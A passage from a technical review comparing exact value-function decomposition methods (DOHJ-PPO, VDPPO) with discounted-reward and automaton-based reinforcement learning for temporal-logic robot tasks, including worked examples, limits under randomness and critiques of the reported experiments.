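Some formulas remain out of reach. One example is

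G(p₁ or F(p₂ ∧ F p₃)).

If p₁ means "no order is waiting", p₂ "the robot is at the pick-up point" and p₃ "the robot is at the customer's door", the formula requires the robot to answer every order with a pick-up and then a delivery. This is an ordinary task for a delivery robot, but So and colleagues report that the formula has no equivalent in the class their method can solve. The product-MDP methods can handle this task.

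The same value function can supervise another controller. So and colleagues let that controller act unless its next action would make the formula impossible to satisfy, in which case they replace that action with the best one. This prevents irreversible mistakes, but the controller can still postpone the goal forever without triggering a replacement. If every "until" in the formula has a deadline, the method guarantees that the whole formula is satisfied, because deadlines turn liveness properties into safety properties.

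### Adding an adversary

Control engineers often want a guarantee against worst-case disturbances, such as wind. They model this as a game in which the controller tries to raise the score and an adversary tries to lower it. The earlier derivation does not apply to this game because it relied on the agent choosing all the later actions.

*Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) proves that the decompositions for reach-always-avoid and for two goals still hold against an adversary. The setting is continuous time with a fixed end time, and the adversary can react to the controller's past actions but cannot foresee later ones.

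Without an adversary, the value of reaching two goals is the better of the values for the two possible orders, but this decomposition fails when there is an adversary. Hirsch and colleagues describe a system that only the disturbance moves. If the disturbance pushes left, the system passes through goal 1 and then goal 2, and if it pushes right, the order is reversed. The system reaches both goals either way, but neither order is guaranteed. The formula with three reach problems still works because it does not fix an order in advance. It requires that the other goal still be reachable from wherever the system reaches the first.

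One application of the reach-always-avoid result is choosing drug doses. The treatment must reach a therapeutic exposure in the blood while the concentration in the kidneys stays below a toxic level. The drug keeps moving into the kidneys after the blood has reached its target, so a plan checked for safety only until then can harm the patient later.

*Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) gives a more general result for tasks in which the system reaches a target under some constraint and then carries out a further task. The decomposition is exact if obeying the constraint until time s and then doing the rest never becomes easier as s gets later. This condition holds when the further task is to reach more goals before a fixed end time, since a later start leaves less time. It also holds when the further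 task is to keep obeying the same constraint. It can fail for a sequence of goals if the constraints become stricter after a goal.

To see why the condition matters, suppose a drone must reach a goal and then stay out of a restricted zone, which it may cross before reaching the goal. The drone is over the goal now, and the wind is about to blow it left or right. If it goes left, it lands safely and never passes the goal again. If it goes right, it crosses the zone, passes over the goal a second time and lands safely.

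The drone succeeds in both cases. After a left turn, the first pass over the goal counts, and after a right turn, the second pass counts. The true value is therefore 1, but the decomposition gives −1 because it evaluates each pass by what the drone can guarantee from then on. The first pass does not count because the wind may still blow the drone into the zone, and the drone can't rely on a second pass because the wind may blow it left.

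### Where exactness stops

The one-player decomposition also needs deterministic dynamics. If a fair coin toss determines the wind, the drone still succeeds with probability 1. At the first pass, its chance of staying out of the zone from then on is 0.5, and its chance of getting a second pass is also 0.5. The decomposition takes the maximum of the two, which is 0.5 instead of the true value of 1. In general, one cannot exchange an average with a maximum or minimum, so the equalities become inequalities.

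Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that a policy-gradient method can still use the equations and has worked in practice. DOHJ-PPO averages over the policy's random actions at each step. The 2025 paper shows that this gives cautious value estimates for random policies, but states that the approximation may be poor in very noisy environments and that guarantees for random dynamics need more work. The exact theory therefore does not cover the original robot example, in which the long route has a 5 per cent risk of an accident.

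The decomposition is exact for the undiscounted value, but the learning algorithms use γ below 1 and neural networks, both of which introduce errors. For reach, avoid and reach-avoid tasks, the discounting error disappears as γ approaches 1, but at any fixed γ below 1 it still affects distant goals and hazards.

The decomposition needs 2^N values for N unordered goals. Sharpless and colleagues argue that this growth is inherent in the task, which resembles the travelling salesman problem, and that automata for the same formulas grow in the same way. They suggest approximating the answer using only part of the graph, but leave this to future work.

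The score also has no term for energy, time or other resources used along the way. Two plans that satisfy the formula equally well have the same undiscounted value even if one uses ten times as much fuel. Sharpless and colleagues propose adding such a term through a Lagrange multiplier or an epigraph formulation, which treats a limit on total resource use as another constraint and searches for the lowest limit that the agent can meet. A multiplier would bring back the weight that constrained methods have to tune.

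Graded scores can also cause odd behaviour. If the safety margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle, a robot may reach its target and then drive far away to increase its margin, although it was already safe. Sharpless and colleagues reply that the designer can replace any score with another that has the same sign everywhere, for example by multiplying a goal's score by ten. They mostly use two-valued scores, which remove the incentive to drive away but give the agent less guidance when it is far from the goal.

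## How the two approaches compare, in theory and in experiments

The table compares four ways of using discounted rewards with exact decomposition. N is the number of goals in the task.

| Method | Quantity optimised | Randomness allowed | Memory needed | Settings to tune | Growth with task size | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added channels | Weighted sum of discounted returns | Yes | None for the sum itself | Weights, γ | One value function per channel | Yes, as another channel |
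| Separate discounts | Weighted sum with unequal discounts | Yes | Time, or a running factor per channel | Weights, one γ per channel | One value function per channel | Yes, as another channel |
| Two-discount surrogate reward | Probability of satisfying the formula, in the limit | Yes | Automaton state | γ and γ_B | About 2^N automaton states for goals in any order | Not in the basic form |
| Ranked or constrained channels | Top-ranked objective first, or reward under a cost limit | Yes | Automaton states, if the objectives are formulas | Tolerances, or cost limit and step size | One value function per objective, plus automata | Yes |
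| Exact decomposition | Best achievable robustness score | Exact only without randomness | Current place in the graph, plus the worst margin if scores are graded | γ, scale of the scores | 2^N values in any order, N + 1 in a fixed order | No |

Decomposition and the automaton methods grow at a similar rate, so they differ mainly in what the agent optimises and how it handles randomness.

### Success probability and safety margin

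In a deterministic environment, the surrogate reward and the robustness score identify the same tasks as possible. When outcomes are random, optimising graded scores can produce a different policy.

Suppose a robot can take a narrow passage or an open road, and its score is its safety margin. The passage always scores 0.1. The road scores 1 with probability 0.6, but the robot hits an obstacle and scores −0.2 with probability 0.4. The average score is 0.52 on the road and 0.1 in the passage, so an agent that maximises the average score takes the road and fails 40 per cent of the time. With discounts close enough to 1, the surrogate reward is higher for the passage, where the robot never fails.

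Scoring success as 1 and failure as −1 removes this disagreement, because a policy that succeeds with probability p then has an average score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which rises with p.

For a single reach-avoid task, two-valued scores also turn the discounted max-min equation into an ordinary discounted reward. The equation gives −1 in a hazard, 1 at the goal, and everywhere else

V = −(1 − γ) + γV⁺.

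Let U = (V + 1)/2. Then U is 0 in a hazard, 1 at the goal and γU⁺ everywhere else. A discounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal gives exactly the same U, provided that the run ends there or at the first hazard. The two agents therefore choose the same actions, including the same mistakes. For example, at γ = 0.9 the max-min agent would also make the three-route robot take the extra option that crashes nine times in ten.

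Combining tasks in a random environment can add an error that the automaton methods avoid. Suppose a robot must reach either of two goal areas and stay safe afterwards.

- The robot always gets to area A, but at the next step it skids into a hazard with probability 0.5. If it does not skid, it stays in the area safely for ever.
- On the way to area B, it crashes with probability 0.3. If it arrives, it is safe for ever.

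Area B is the better choice, with a success probability of 0.7 compared with 0.5 for area A. The correct average scores are 0.4 for B and 0 for A.

DOHJ-PPO, an algorithm for two-objective tasks by Sharpless and colleagues, uses a stochastic reach-avoid equation that takes the maximum for each outcome and then averages. When the robot arrives in A, its avoid value is 0, so the target score is also 0. The next state has value 1 without a skid and −1 with one. The maxima are therefore max{0, 1} = 1 and max{0, −1} = 0, which average to 0.5. Ignoring discounting, an agent that applies this equation to random skids prefers A, because the value after a skid still includes the robot's average prospects from before the skid. A product MDP with the surrogate reward, also without discounting, gives 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, so an agent using it selects B.

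### When the whole task is out of reach

Sharpless and colleagues argue, in the February 2026 version of their paper on VDPPO (their algorithm for larger formulas), that a robustness value stays informative when a task is impossible, because maximising it minimises the degree of failure. Two-valued scores lack this property, since every policy scores −1 on an impossible task.

This is only partly true with graded scores. Suppose the goal score is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and the robot cannot get closer than 3 metres. It scores min{−3, 2} = −3 if it keeps 2 metres away from every obstacle, and min{−3, −2} = −3 if it drives 2 metres into a forbidden zone. The robot has no reason to stay safe, because the score depends only on the part of the task that goes worst. The surrogate reward has the same weakness, while a separate hazard penalty would still make the safe policy score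 higher.

Partial credit can also lead an agent to give up a task that it could complete. This happens in the earlier example of a goal in a pit if the pit is one step away, goal 2 is six steps away in the other direction, each goal gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. Entering the pit at once returns 1, while visiting goal 2 first and then walking seven steps to the pit returns 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹² = 0.873. An agent with added channels therefore enters the pit and never reaches goal 2, even with the joint-best update, whereas an agent with exact decomposition goes to goal 2 first. Raising γ to 0.99 also makes the agent with added channels visit both goals, because doing so then returns 1.84.

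### Tests on two objectives

Hsu and colleagues compared a reach-avoid value with a discounted sum in 2021. For single reach-avoid tasks, the result of such a comparison depends heavily on the scores and on when a run ends, because the two methods are equivalent with two-valued scores and a suitable stopping rule.

Sharpless and colleagues tested DOHJ-PPO, published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, on harder tasks. In a small grid demonstration, an agent drifted upwards and could steer left, right or straight ahead. The older reach-avoid method learned to reach the target without touching an obstacle, but some of its runs ended where a later collision was unavoidable. An agent trained to stay safe after arrival avoided those places.

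The main experiments used four simulated systems: a one-legged hopper, an F-16 aircraft, the SafetyGym robot benchmark and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). The agent had to either reach a target and always avoid hazards, or reach two targets. Sharpless and colleagues compared DOHJ-PPO with ten other methods.

- CPPO, PPO-LAG, P2BPO and LOGBAR turn constraints into part of a mixed objective.
- RESPO, RCPPO and Hsu and colleagues' reach-avoid method come from reachability.
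- D-STL splits a temporal-logic task into parts, SPARSE gives a sparse reward for satisfying the formula, and a version of PPO uses multi-objective reinforcement learning.

The evaluation used 1,000 test trajectories from new random starting states, drawn from the same distribution as in training. DOHJ-PPO came first or second in success rate on every task, and its lead grew on harder tasks such as HalfCheetah. Nearly all the methods often achieved one objective, but few reliably achieved both. DOHJ-PPO also had the fastest completion times across the tasks.

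This supports the claim that combining two objectives is harder than achieving either alone, but it does not show that discounted channels in general are the cause. The multi-objective PPO is the closest baseline to the added-channel methods, but the comparison omits HRA, RD², and any method that uses Pitis's history-dependent weights. Sharpless and colleagues do cite all three in the conference paper as work that still relies on discounted sums.

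They also tested DOHJ-PPO with random dynamics, which its theory does not cover. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 to HalfCheetah's velocities and angular velocities, but not to its positions, to avoid disturbing the physics of ground contact. Each comparison included the three best baselines for that task.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Reach a target and always avoid hazards | DOHJ-PPO's best success rate was 8 to 22 per cent above the next best up to moderate noise; all methods did equally badly at high noise |
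| Reach two targets | DOHJ-PPO's lead was over 30 per cent at every noise level except moderate, where it was over 15 per cent |

These results suggest that the approximation can tolerate some noise. However, the learning curves show the maximum over three training runs. A method that succeeds fully in one run and fails in the other two would score 100 per cent, although its average is 33 per cent. The noise perturbs every movement slightly, so the test may also miss errors like the one in the skidding example, where a single random event decides the outcome.

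D-STL is a useful comparison for DOHJ-PPO because it also splits the task. In the two-target test, D-STL reached its best performance sooner, but DOHJ-PPO's best was about twice as high in three of the four noise settings. Splitting the task therefore does not by itself account for DOHJ-PPO's results, although it may explain part of its advantage over methods that treat the task as a whole.

### Tests on longer formulas

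Sharpless and colleagues published the later VDPPO results at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference. They compared VDPPO with four methods that can learn or plan without a formula for the dynamics.

- LCRL gives the agent an automaton state.
- TL-MPPI samples many possible trajectories and improves the ones with the best robustness scores.
- PPO uses the robustness score as its reward.
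- PPO-LSTM does the same but adds a neural network with memory.

The three learning baselines had the same number of update steps as VDPPO. Each method used three training seeds and 256 test starting states, and the main measure was the share of finite runs that satisfied the formula. The February version included only LCRL and TL-MPPI as baselines but also tested larger teams.

| Test | Task | Reported result |
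|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Reach N targets in any order and avoid buildings | All methods solved one target and got worse as N grew; VDPPO did best |
| Depth | Reach N targets in a fixed order and avoid buildings | VDPPO reliably reached up to 128 targets |
| Depth, February version | The same kind of task with five targets | LCRL and TL-MPPI succeeded at most 40 per cent of the time |
| Team size, February version | Increase the number of agents and targets together | VDPPO was the only method to solve the task with five agents |
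| Herding, 30 dimensions | Two agents guide others through a gap and keep them at a target | VDPPO had the highest success rate by a wide margin |
| Delivery, 18 dimensions | Two fast agents keep visiting targets and a slower supply agent | VDPPO had the highest success rate by a wide margin |
| Manipulator, 39 dimensions | A robot arm puts a cube in a drawer and keeps it closed | VDPPO had the highest success rate by a wide margin |

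The breadth and depth tests used a simple simulated vehicle with limits on its speed and acceleration, so that the difficulty came mostly from the formula. In the herding and delivery tasks, the baselines tended to become too cautious. On the manipulator task, they did better at first but performed poorly on the full sequence.

In the delivery task, a target jumps to a new random place after each visit, so the environment is not deterministic. This kind of randomness is fairly harmless to a two-valued score as long as the agents can reach every new target, because the task then always remains possible. The delivery result provides little evidence about tasks that a random accident can make impossible.

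Sharpless and colleagues report that sharing the value and policy networks made training almost N times faster for a graph of N values. Sharing only the value network lowered success rates, while sharing only the policy network raised them.

The researchers also tried herding and delivery on real robots. In herding, a small drone and a four-legged robot had to guide three "sheep" drones through a narrow gap and keep them at a target. The sheep followed a fixed rule of moving away from the nearest obstacle or agent. The herding drone learned to fly through the gap and collect the herd, while the slower four-legged robot waited on the other side and then stopped the herd from spreading out.

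In the delivery experiment, two drones had to visit changing targets and keep returning to the four-legged robot for supplies. Obstacles confined that robot to a central area where the drones could not fly. It learned to move towards each drone in turn so they could meet near the edge. Sharpless and colleagues report that the robots completed deliveries without crashing, but give no success rate. One laptop received every robot's position and chose all the actions, so these experiments tested central control with good information.

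### Why decomposition helps with long tasks

Sharpless and colleagues claim that exact decomposition avoids approximating the meaning of a formula and avoids sparse rewards over long horizons. They contrast it with earlier methods that approximate maxima and minima with sums.

Such an approximation can change whether a run counts as a success. For example, a designer might replace the maximum of the goal scores r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on with

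(1/β) log(e^βr₀ + e^βr₁ + e^βr₂ + …).

This formula is close to the true maximum when β is large. But if a robot stays outside the goal with a score of −0.5 for 1,000 steps and β = 10, the formula gives −0.5 + log(1,000)/10 = 0.19, which wrongly indicates that the robot reached the goal. Exact decomposition uses the true maximum, −0.5, so this part of the claim is right for the undiscounted value. However, training still uses discounted equations, which can change the sign of a value when the goal is distant or recurring.

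The claim about sparse rewards needs qualifying, because within each subtask a two-valued score gives no more guidance than a single reward at the target. VDPPO's experiments mostly use such scores, with graded ones for events that an agent rarely encounters. Decomposition helps by shortening the distance to the reward, because the agent can learn each stage of a long task separately.

Suppose an untrained agent reaches each of five targets in 30 per cent of its attempts, independently of the others. It would then reach all five targets in a fixed order in 0.3⁵ of its runs, or about one in 400. VDPPO collects separate runs for every value in the graph, so it can practise reaching the last target before it has learned to reach the first four.

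This is probably the main reason for the result with 128 targets, because the optimal plan is often the same under a discounted reward. One example is a deterministic task with single-state targets in a fixed order, two-valued scores and no safety requirement after the last target. If the fastest safe plan takes n steps, VDPPO's equations give a value of 2γⁿ − 1 at the start, while an agent with an automaton state and a discounted reward of 1 for finishing has a value of γⁿ. Both values are highest for the fastest safe plan, so an advantage in this setting has to come from learning that plan more easily.

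Discounting is also a practical problem for long chains. If 128 targets are ten steps apart, the task takes 1,280 steps. At γ = 0.99, the value of success at the start is only about 0.000005 above the value of failure. The value of success is non-negative only if γ is at least about 0.9995. The reported success therefore depends on training choices as well as the decomposition theorem.

Automaton methods can also train on later stages early, as Voloshin and colleagues' replay method does by reusing each real step for every automaton state. Giving LCRL the same replay, or starting some of its runs in later automaton states, would show how much of VDPPO's advantage comes from this extra training.

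### What the experiments leave open

In both papers, the researchers ran the baselines themselves, and some of their choices may have favoured their own algorithm. Sharpless and colleagues implemented LCRL as a version of PPO and gave it the same parameters as VDPPO. They describe this as a fair comparison, and it does keep the training algorithms similar. But parameters that suit one method may not suit another, so tuning each method separately with the same budget would also have been useful.

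TL-MPPI planned 100 steps ahead, with 1,000 samples and 20 rounds of improvement per step, so no single plan could complete a chain of targets that takes more than 100 steps. Plain PPO is also handicapped because it has no memory of which targets it has reached. PPO-LSTM is the fairer comparison on tasks where that matters.

Finite tests are also a weak check on requirements that must hold indefinitely. A patrol robot that crashes at step 1,100 can still pass a test that stops at step 1,000. Even for safety within the test period, 256 successful runs out of 256 would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.2 per cent. That may be enough for comparing algorithms but not for certifying a vehicle.

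The most important gap is that neither paper directly compares exact decomposition with the methods it cites as "multiple discounted rewards". The February VDPPO paper uses that phrase for HRA, RD² and Pitis's work on combining objectives, but neither it nor the conference version includes any of the three as a baseline. This is understandable because Sharpless and colleagues chose baselines that can handle temporal-logic tasks, which none of the three methods was designed for.

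A fair comparison would give the discounted channels the joint-best update and a record of progress through the task. Both methods should be trained on every subtask, with the same network size and number of environment steps. The tests could then gradually add random accidents and measure the probability of satisfying the whole formula.

To isolate the effect of the maxima and minima, one version of this experiment would keep VDPPO's graph and training runs but replace each reach-avoid equation with a discounted reward for reaching that subtask's target. For a single subtask with two-valued scores, the two methods should give the same results apart from learning error. Any consistent difference on larger tasks would come from how the values combine or from the graded scores.

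### The case for discounted channels

Discounted channels have a clear advantage when there are many small goals and the agent does not have to reach all of them. The Pac-Boy maze had 75 possible fruit positions. A separate value for every set of remaining fruit would require 2⁷⁵ values, or about 4 × 10²², while a channel for each position requires 75. This reduction is only possible because each channel ignores most of the other fruit, which can make the total value wrong. That error may be acceptable in a game where the agent loses one point for missing a fruit, but it may not be in a task where a robot must visit every location.

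They also suit noisy environments, because their Bellman equations already include averaging. If the designer wants the probability of satisfying a formula instead of a sum, the surrogate reward on a product MDP keeps this advantage, provided its discounts are close enough to 1.

Resource use is another reason to keep a discounted reward. Suppose a delivery drone can take a route that succeeds with probability 0.99 and uses 40 units of energy, or one that succeeds with probability 0.98 and uses 10. A method that maximises only the probability of satisfying the formula selects the first route. But if a successful delivery is worth less than 3,000 units of energy, the second route is better, because it saves 30 units and lowers the probability of success by only 0.01. A designer can express this preference by adding an energy channel with a suitable weight. If the value of a delivery is hard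 to state in units of energy, a constrained method can minimise energy use while keeping the probability of failure at or below 2 per cent.
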